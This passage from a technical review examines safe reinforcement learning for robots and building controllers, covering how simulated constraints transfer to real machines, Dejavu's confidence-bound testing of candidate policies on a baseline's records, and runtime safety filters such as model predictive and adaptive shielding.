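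The trials are much weaker evidence about how often SPiDR fails. Ten trials without a fall are still consistent with a true fall rate of about one in four. A car that hits an obstacle in one drive out of five has a 33 per cent chance of completing five drives without a collision. Since the cost depends on kinetic energy, a rare crash at high speed could make the true average cost much higher than the measured average.

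The car also started every trial from roughly the same position, and the goal and obstacles never moved. Hundreds of further drives would improve the estimate only for that course.

The result is also less independent of real data than it seems, because although the policies never trained on such data, it helped to choose among them through the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high λ on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the car they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and they highlight 45 as the value that met the constraint with good performance.

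The team replies that the first policy run on the machine will be safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials are only for improving performance. This is reasonable, but the developer must know in advance how large λ needs to be. The procedure also favours the least cautious setting that happened to pass, much as picking the best checkpoint favours a network that scored well by chance. A developer can keep a safety margin by stopping before the real cost reaches the limit.

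### Joint limits that carried over

Other constraints have transferred without SPiDR's penalty. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. They used 11 constraints, including limits on joint movement, foot slip and body contact with the ground. First, in randomised simulators, a "teacher" network learned to walk within the constraints, with access to hidden information such as ground friction. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher using only measurements available on a real robot. The student runs on the robot, although its own training does not include the constraints.

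The team ran the policies on two real quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. The robots crossed stairs, slippery hills, loose planks and piles of leaves with hidden obstacles. The team also recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo on a hiking route and a campus route, and calculated three of the costs:

| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot |
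|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Each cost is the share of joint readings outside the desired range. The robot has 12 joints, and its policy acts 100 times a second, so 25 minutes correspond to 1.8 million readings of each kind. A joint-angle cost of 0.007 would mean about 12,600 readings outside the range. Not all of these readings indicate danger, because the engineers set some ranges to get a particular style of movement.

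According to As and colleagues, studies of this kind use constraints to shape the gait rather than to ensure safety, and check them in simulation. The first point is fair for several of the 11 constraints, but the second leaves out Raibo's 25 minutes of measurements. Those measurements are good evidence that constraint costs close to zero in simulation can stay close to zero on a real robot, over rough ground and without training on real data.

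However, the team calculated real-world costs only for quantities that the robot's sensors measure directly. Body contact with the ground is closer to actual harm than an extreme joint angle, but it is one of the eight constraints without a real-world figure.

Raibo's policy also had room for error, because its simulated costs were well below the limits. This comes from the training method, which maximises

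$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k}\log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

where J is the expected reward, J_{C_k} is the expected cost for constraint k, d_k is its limit and t is a setting the developer chooses. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the policy loses more and more by getting closer.

The setting t controls the size of the margin. In simulation, the joint-angle cost was 0.004 with t = 10, 0.015 with t = 100 and 0.023 with t = 1,000, against the limit of 0.025. With t = 1,000, the robot also exceeded its limit on unwanted body movement. If the simulator underestimated the joint-angle cost by 0.005, a policy trained with t = 100 would still meet the limit on the real robot, but one trained with t = 1,000 would not.

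### Five hundred drives with a wheeled robot

Avoiding collisions during navigation has proved harder to transfer to real robots than staying within joint limits. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the AutoCost group) trained a policy called VIA on a simulated TurtleBot3 in a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. They then ran it on a different robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with a matching layout.

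The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. Coming within 0.4 metres counted as a collision and ended the episode. The constraint was stricter than usual because the cost included near misses and because training limited the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) instead of the average over all episodes.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot, 500 trials |
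|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States rated safe by the verification method | 99.1% | 99.2% |

This result is good evidence that simulation-trained policies work. The policy moved to a different robot with no further training and reached its goal in nine drives out of ten, despite sensor noise and motor delays. He and colleagues call it a successful transfer. The result is much less encouraging for safety, because the collision rate was nearly five times the simulated one. A delivery robot making 50 trips a day would have less than one collision a day at the simulated rate, but four at the real rate.

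With 500 trials, the real collision rate is fairly precise. Eight per cent is about 40 collisions, so if the trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 6 and 11 per cent. The simulated rate is less certain. The team tested five trained networks on ten fixed routes each, so one collision in a round of 50 runs changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The exact size of the increase is therefore unclear, but a real collision rate of 8 per cent would be unacceptable for most deployments, whatever the simulated rate.

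The simulated results also suggest that average cost can be a misleading measure of safety. RCPO, a method that limits the plain average, had the lowest average cost (1.17) but collided in 4.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.7 per cent for VIA, which had an average cost of 1.52. The costs varied a lot between networks, so this ranking is uncertain, but the rules of the task could easily produce it. A collision ends the episode, so no more cost is added, and a quick crash can accumulate less cost than a long drive 45 centimetres from an obstacle.

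The last row of the table comes from a mathematical check of the trained network, which works as follows:

1. The program takes a state that the robot visited and assumes that each sensor reading may be wrong by a small amount.
2. It calculates bounds on the speed and turning rate that the network could choose given such errors.
3. It selects nine combinations of speed and turning rate from within these bounds.
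4. It predicts the robot's path for one control interval under each combination and rates the state as safe if none of the paths leads to a collision.

The share of safe states was almost the same in simulation and reality, which the team takes as a sign that the policy kept its safety margin. But the collision rate rose sharply, so the safety check missed whatever caused the extra collisions. The check covers only one interval ahead and uses a simple model of how the wheels move the robot. If the motors respond late or the robot drifts over several intervals, each state can pass the check shortly before a crash.

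### Learned control in working buildings

These robot trials were short. Cooling systems run all day and are expensive to operate, so they are a natural place to look for longer experience with learned controllers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent called *BCOOLER* and reports live experiments conducted with the building-management company Trane Technologies.

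*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the experiments comparing BCOOLER with the existing controllers at a university cooling plant and in a building that housed shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The two controllers ran on alternate days so that weather conditions would be similar. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each change and compared periods with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the other building.

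The design would also suit robot trials. A developer could alternate a new policy with the old one and compare their incidents under the same conditions. But energy savings don't show how often a controller exceeded a safety limit, and the survey classes the work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. BCOOLER also learned offline rather than by trial and error in a simulator, so its success is not evidence that simulated constraints transfer to real systems.

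Before the experiments in a working building began, the team, Trane and the facility managers drew up a long list of limits, something the managers had never had to do. The program removed every action that would break one of them. Sometimes no action was left because some of the limits conflicted, and the engineers had to find and correct those. They also discovered that the existing controller had taken actions that the list prohibited for BCOOLER. Some of the limits were evidently stricter than the building's normal operation, so a count of violations against such a list could overstate the danger.

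*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares another learning agent with a rule-based controller in a case study of an Australian university. The agent delivered more cooling per unit of energy, with a coefficient of performance of 8.81 compared with 8.03. But it also broke the lower limit on chiller load more often, for short periods when the campus needed little cooling. The paper still concludes that the agent adhered to the constraints better overall. A facility manager would find separate figures for each limit more useful, because better temperature control doesn't make up for wear on a chiller that runs below its minimum load.

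### Flying and walking robots

Recent work has tested constrained policies on less stable machines. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports whole-body movement by a Unitree G1 humanoid and collision-free flight between waypoints by a Crazyflie, a small drone, both without further training on the real machine. Its algorithm is designed to keep the policy within the constraint throughout training with high probability, provided the initial policy is safe. If training takes place in a simulator, this guarantee holds only in the simulator. The tests on real robots are separate evidence, and their value depends on how many there were and how difficult they were.

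Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They ran a policy trained with safe reinforcement learning on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 controlled joints, and counted 10.04 constraint violations per second. A safety filter that corrected the policy's commands at run time reduced the rate to 0.80 per second. These figures aren't comparable with Raibo's, because the robots, the limits and the way of counting all differ. But they show that a real robot can still break its limits many times a second when it relies on safe reinforcement learning alone.

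An earlier approach, from Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, assumes from the start that one policy may not be safe enough. It trains two:

- A *performance policy* learns to complete the task and earn reward.
- A *backup policy* learns only to avoid failure. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that judges a future path by its most dangerous moment instead of its total cost. A long safe drive therefore can't make up for one collision.

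Between the first simulator and the real world, the method adds a "lab" stage, which As and colleagues describe as fine-tuning in a more accurate simulator. There the performance policy keeps exploring, and the backup policy overrides actions it classifies as unsafe. The robot can then correct some errors from the first simulator before it reaches a real building, but As and colleagues note that the more accurate simulator takes a lot of computation.

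In its last step, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well a learned system will do on unseen cases, to calculate a lower limit on expected performance and safety in new environments. The limit holds with high probability if those environments come from the same distribution as the ones in the lab stage. A robot trained in a varied sample of simulated offices could have a valid guarantee for other offices of that kind, but the guarantee would no longer apply if the real offices had glass doors and the simulated ones did not.

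## Checking a policy with real data and filtering its actions

A developer can rely less on the simulated score by testing a new policy against records from the real environment before the policy controls the robot there. The developer can also check each action while the robot is running and replace the dangerous ones.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from an old policy's trips

Tangri and Calliess developed a method called Dejavu for the test before deployment. It requires a safe policy, the baseline, that already runs in the deployment environment. The candidate that might replace it doesn't act there until it has passed the test. The method works as follows:

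1. The baseline controls the robot, which records every state, action and cost.
2. The program trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from its behaviour. It then freezes the candidate.
3. It reweights the recorded costs according to how likely the candidate was to take the same actions.
4. From the reweighted costs, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost in the real environment.
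5. If the bound is at or below the cost limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the program collects another batch of trips and updates the bound.
6. If the bound is still too high after a set number of trips, the program rejects the candidate and tests the next one, starting with the same records. It can also reject a candidate early if it has little prospect of passing.

The third step applies importance sampling to the robot's actions. For each recorded action, the program divides the candidate's probability of taking it by the baseline's:

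$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{cand}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

It then multiplies each cost by all the ratios up to that step, so the weighted cost of a trip is

$$X = \sum_{t}\gamma^t\,(\rho_0\,\rho_1\cdots\rho_t)\,c_t$$

Averaged over many baseline trips, X equals the cost the candidate would incur over trips of the same length.

Suppose a trip has two steps, and at each one the robot takes either a shortcut with a cost of 1 or a detour with no cost. The baseline takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a shortcut and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a detour. Without discounting, the possible trips are:

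| Recorded trip | Baseline's probability | Weights at steps 1 and 2 | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, shortcut | 0.04 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| Shortcut, detour | 0.16 | 2 and 1.5 | 2 |
| Detour, shortcut | 0.16 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Detour, detour | 0.64 | 0.75 and 0.56 | 0 |

The average weighted cost is 0.04 × 6 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.8. This equals the candidate's expected cost, since it takes the shortcut an average of 0.4 times per step over two steps. The baseline's average cost is 0.4.

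The calculation doesn't require a model of the floor. If a real shortcut sometimes ends in a skid, the skid is equally likely whichever policy chose the shortcut, so its probability cancels out of the ratio. A poor simulator therefore doesn't bias the estimate, though it will tend to produce candidate policies that fail the test.

The baseline must have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If it never takes the shortcut, the records contain no information about shortcuts. A conventional controller that always responds the same way to a given situation can't serve as a baseline unless the developer adds some randomness to its actions.

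Long trips create another problem because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Even if each ratio is typically within 4.5 per cent of 1, the product over 1,000 steps can easily differ from 1 by a factor of four. A few trips with huge weights would then dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess cap the product, at about 2.72 in their experiments. In the example, the cap reduces the weight of 4 to 2.72 and the estimated cost from 0.80 to 0.75. Capping can only make a candidate look safer than it is, so their proof assumes that the product never exceeds the cap. The penalty in the second step is meant to keep the candidate close enough to the baseline to satisfy this assumption.

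### A bound that allows repeated checks

Dejavu checks its bound after every batch, so it needs an anytime-valid bound, which holds however often the program checks it.

The method uses an imaginary gambler. Let Y_n be the weighted cost of trip n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be a possible value of its true average. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each trip that the cost will be below m:

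$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

K_n is the capital after trip n, and λ_n is the stake, which depends only on earlier trips. If the true average is m, the bets are fair and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, a gambler whose capital reaches 20 can rule out m at 95 per cent confidence, however many trips that takes. Higher averages are also ruled out, because they would make the bets unfavourable. The upper bound is the lowest value of m ruled out.

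### Spreading the permitted error over endless updates

A developer who keeps improving a robot will run many such tests. If each has a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe candidate, these chances add up to 100 per cent after 20 tests, and the guarantee no longer means anything. Dejavu divides a fixed total α into shares that shrink quickly enough for an endless series to add up to α:

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1\cdot 2}+\frac{1}{2\cdot 3}+\frac{1}{3\cdot 4}+\cdots\right)=\alpha$$

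In the experiments, α was 7.5 per cent, so the first three shares were 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 per cent. Tangri and Calliess allowed another 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. Under the assumptions of the proof, the probability that the robot ever runs a policy above the cost limit is therefore at most 10 per cent, regardless of the number of updates.

Shrinking shares would make each new candidate harder to approve, so Dejavu carries the error allowance from each successful test over to the next. The overall guarantee still holds because a test that approves a safe candidate hasn't used up its allowance. If an approved candidate is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. Dejavu also reserves part of each share in case it has to test several candidates against the same baseline. The first test therefore uses 1.875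 per cent. If every candidate passes, the allowance rises to 2.7 per cent, then 3.2 per cent, and eventually approaches 4.8 per cent.

The developer can't use the current baseline's records, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose candidates. Suppose a candidate fails, and the developer finds from the records that a particular corner was responsible and retrains the policy to handle it. Testing the new candidate on the same records would break the guarantee, much as picking the checkpoint with the best score biases that score.

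High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), an older method published by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh in 2015, also reweights a baseline's data and deploys a candidate only if a confidence bound clears a threshold. According to Tangri and Calliess, HCPI fixes the amount of data in advance and its guarantee covers one test at a time. In their comparison, each HCPI test had an error allowance of 7.5 per cent. They had enough data for about 30 tests, but the allowances add up to more than 100 per cent after 14 tests.

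### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu with a second simulator in place of the real world. They made the training simulator deliberately optimistic:

| Task | What incurs a cost of 1 per step | Cost limit (discounted) | Main differences in the deployment environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | A running robot exceeds 3.21 metres per second | 5 | Motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger, up to 20 per cent less damping |
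| PointGoal | The robot enters one of 16 hazards or gets too close to a wall | 8 | Motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger, actions take effect one step late |
| IcyLake | The agent steps on an icy tile in a 4 × 4 grid | 1.4 | Success setting of 30 to 40 per cent instead of 50 |

Each method ran 20 times per task. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO, which trained directly in the deployment environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy.

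SPiDR, which penalises actions where simulators disagree, also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Its penalty had to suit each environment, so the team tried four or five penalty weights per task, each in three runs in the deployment environment, and chose 0.1, 0.1 and 5. On two of the tasks, the weights tried included zero, which removes the penalty. On a real robot, this tuning would have meant running policies that nobody had shown to be safe. For Dejavu, the team used one anchor and cap setting on all three tasks, which they had chosen on a separate benchmark.

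However, SPiDR needed no deployment data apart from this tuning. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.65 million on PointGoal and 0.8 million on IcyLake. At 20 decisions per second, a robot would need about 133 hours to complete 9.57 million steps.

The safe results don't follow strictly from the theorem, because the weights did exceed the cap. On average, the capped weights kept 80 per cent of their total on HalfCheetahVelocity, 92 per cent on PointGoal and 98 per cent on IcyLake. Tangri and Calliess prove that the cap can hide a cost of at most

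$$c_{\max}\sum_{t}\gamma^t(1-\varrho_t)$$

where ϱ_t is the share of the weight kept at step t. If this share was 0.8 throughout on HalfCheetahVelocity, with γ = 0.99, the hidden cost could be as high as 20, four times the limit. This worst case requires all the lost weight to fall on unsafe steps, and the results suggest that the real error was much smaller. But the low violation rate is then an experimental finding, and 20 runs can't confirm a failure probability of 10 per cent. Even with no failures, the true probability could be 13.9 per cent.

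### What the test requires of a developer

Dejavu can't approve the first policy in a new setting, because it needs a baseline whose safety the developer has already established. For a delivery robot, the baseline might be a very slow policy that the developer has tested on its own trips. Each candidate policy must stay close to the current baseline, so the robot may need many updates to get from slow to fast driving.

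The amount of data needed depends heavily on the gap between the candidate's cost and the limit. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the capped weighted cost of a trip can reach 272, so the limit of 5 is less than 2 per cent of the range. Even if every recorded trip had zero cost, the gambler's capital would grow by only 0.9 per cent per trip, and the first test would need 427 trips of 1,000 steps. If the candidate's expected cost were 4, it would need more than 2,100 trips on average. The experiment allowed 1,024 new trips per test, so it would usually have rejected this safe candidate.

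Near-zero limits take much more data to check. With a limit of 0.1 instead of 5, the first test would need more than 22,000 trips without a recorded cost, or over 300 hours of driving at 20 decisions per second. A developer could reduce the driving time with shorter trips or a tighter cap on the weights, but a tighter cap also makes the test more likely to miss costs.

The guarantee also assumes that trips are independent, start from the same distribution of situations and have fixed dynamics. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time. For example, records from a dry summer can't show how safe a candidate policy would be on wet floors in winter.

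The bound applies to expected cost, so single trips can still go far over the limit. It also covers only the costs that the robot's sensors record.

### Acting only when a backup could still recover

A safety filter works while the robot is running. Bastani's version, model predictive shielding, combines the learned policy with a backup policy that only has to keep the robot safe. Before each action:

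1. The filter predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. From there, it simulates the backup policy for up to a set number of steps.
3. If the backup reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state, the robot takes the learned policy's action.
4. Otherwise, the robot takes the backup's action.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and needs 0.5 metres to stop. It is heading for a staircase 0.62 metres away, and its policy selects full speed at every step. After one more step at full speed, the robot would be 0.52 metres from the edge and could still stop, so the filter accepts the action. Another step would bring it to 0.42 metres, which is too close to stop in time, so the filter applies the brakes instead and the robot stops 2 centimetres from the edge.

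Bastani proves by induction that the robot stays safe if it starts in a state where the backup can keep it safe. The filter accepts an action only after checking that the backup can recover afterwards, and if it rejects the action, the robot continues with a backup plan already known to work. The proof assumes known dynamics without random effects and accurate information about obstacles.

The backup consists of a recovery policy, which brings the robot to a safe resting state, for example by braking, and a second controller that keeps it there. The recovery policy can be an unproven neural network because the filter simulates it before relying on it. If the policy recovers poorly, the filter rejects more actions, which makes the robot slower but no less safe. In the cart-pole experiment, a filter without a recovery policy kept the pole up but hardly let the cart move.

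The filter only has to check the robot's current situation, which takes far less computation than proving in advance that a policy is safe in every possible state. It can also handle layouts that weren't in training, as long as the robot detects the obstacles.

### Whether a filter has to reduce reward

A filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then blocked its usual path with new obstacles. Without a filter, the agent hit one. With a filter that replaced every dangerous move with a stop, the agent stayed safe but got stuck in front of the obstacles.

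Their own filter replans when it detects that the policy would soon become unsafe. It copies the agent's estimates of future reward for nearby states and updates the copies with simulated moves, accounting for how the filter would correct each move. Looking one step ahead, the agent reached the goal in about 6 per cent more steps than the shortest safe path. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to about 5 per cent but took 50 per cent more computing time per step. The safety guarantee assumes that the developer supplies a correct safety model and a safe fallback controller.

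*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filtering need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually achieve. The result applies to a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. Safety here means never entering a failure state, which is stricter than a limit on average cost.

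The argument compares training with the filter to choosing directly among all safe policies. A perfect filter doesn't alter the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter has corrected its actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. Therefore

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\text{filtered}}^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s)$$

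where V is the expected discounted reward from state s. For instance, suppose a robot can safely drive at 0.5 or 1 metre per second but not at 1.5. A filter that blocks only the highest speed leaves the best safe choice available. A filter that also blocks 1 metre per second is safe but reduces the achievable reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a car-like robot in Safety-Gymnasium. One task had a fixed goal and four pillars, and the other involved circling inside a square boundary. They trained each method five times. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre and checked that the robot could come to a stop. With this filter, no violations occurred during training, which lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. Some violations occurred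 with it, though fewer than with CPO or with SAC, which ignored cost but ended the episode after a violation. With both filters, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

These results support the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The pillars and boundary stayed in the same place, and the filter that prevented all violations could predict braking accurately because the robot was simulated. The theorem also requires every possible outcome of an allowed action to be safe. If a wheel can slip by any distance, even if large slips are very unlikely, a robot moving near a staircase may have no action that meets this requirement.

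The zero violations are also a result of the policy and filter working together. During training, the filter corrects dangerous actions without an extra penalty, so the policy has little reason to stop proposing them. A developer who tests the policy with the filter and then deploys it alone has no evidence that it is safe.

### A filter that adapts to hidden changes

Continually correcting a filter's predictions while the robot runs can reduce its dependence on a fixed model. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for environments where properties such as friction and mass change between episodes and the robot can't observe them directly.

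The filter predicts the next state by combining several neural networks, g_1 to g_k:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks stay fixed after training on 1,000 recorded episodes. The filter recalculates the coefficients b_i from recent movements, so the same networks can model a light robot on a rough floor or a heavy robot on a smooth one. The policy also receives the coefficients as inputs.

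To allow for wrong predictions, the filter uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error margin from past errors. In its basic form with 100 past errors and a target failure rate of 2 per cent, the margin Γ is the 99th smallest error. The filter then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, it acts without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the filter predicts where each would lead.
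3. For each action, the filter subtracts 2Γ from the predicted gap to the nearest obstacle. One Γ allows for error in the robot's predicted position and the other for error in the obstacle's.
4. The robot picks at random from the highest-scoring actions whose remaining gap is positive. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the highest score.

If the predicted gap is 12 centimetres and Γ is 4, the score is 4 and the action qualifies. If the floor becomes slippery and Γ rises to 7, the score falls to −2 and the same action no longer qualifies. The margin therefore responds to errors the robot has experienced, even if their cause was missing from the training simulator.

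Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

$$\text{cost rate} \le \delta + \bar{\varepsilon}(1-\delta)$$

Here δ is the target failure rate of the predictions, and ε̄ accounts for situations where the filter finds no action it can rate as safe. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. With ε̄ = 0.05, it allows 69. This is a much weaker guarantee than near-zero constraint violations, partly because the filter usually looks only one or two steps ahead and has no backup plan. A fast robot may already be unable to stop by the time the filter detects a problem.

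The tests used two robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs for each method. During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The final tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, as well as more obstacles. The full method also trained the policy to avoid actions with a high predicted long-term cost. It generally balanced cost and reward better than six competing methods, even though they received the true values of the hidden parameters. The robot was close enough to an obstacle to trigger the filter's full check on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute than with the underlying algorithm alone.

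The error margin can adjust only after predictions have gone wrong. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the filter collects errors without applying the margin. When a robot later moves from a dry corridor to a wet one, its margin is still based on the dry floor. With the basic calculation above, one huge error from a slip among 100 small errors wouldn't change the margin, because the 99th smallest error would still be small. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version, but it also adjusts only after errors occur. They tested the method only in simulation and warn that its probabilistic guarantees could create false confidence outside the assumed conditions. They recommend using it as one of several layers of protection.

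### What the filter has to get right

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot and the floor, as the braking example shows. Suppose the floor near the staircase is wet, and the robot needs 1 metre to stop instead of 0.5. The filter still predicts a stop within 0.5 metres, so it starts braking only when the robot is 0.52 metres from the edge. The robot then reaches the stairs at about 0.7 metres per second, even though the filter followed its algorithm exactly.

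A sensor error can have the same result. If the floor is dry but the distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too far, the robot is only 0.42 metres from the edge when the filter brakes, and it goes over. If the sensor doesn't detect the staircase at all, the filter never intervenes. An imperfect filter can still help, as in Muraccioli and colleagues' test on a humanoid robot.

If a filter uses the training simulator as its model, it protects against the policy's errors but not the simulator's. It would approve the shortcut beside the wrongly modelled kerb, because its model has the same mistake.

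Even so, a filter can make the safety argument much easier to check. With the braking filter, the developer has to show that the robot detects obstacles and stops within a certain distance, instead of showing that a large neural network behaves well in every situation it will encounter. They can measure the stopping distance directly on dry, wet and sloping floors, at different speeds and loads, and give the filter the longest distance they measured, plus a margin. The robot will then drive more slowly on dry floors, because the filter always allows for wet ones. Such a filter is no longer the least restrictive one possible, so it can reduce the achievable reward.

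The developer could also combine a filter with Dejavu. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, and the reweighting could do the same. The robot would run the baseline with the filter on and record the baseline's proposed actions before any correction. The ratios would compare the two policies' probabilities of proposing those actions, and the recorded costs would include any failures the filter let through. The resulting bound would apply to the candidate and filter together, provided the developer uses the same filter throughout data collection and deployment.
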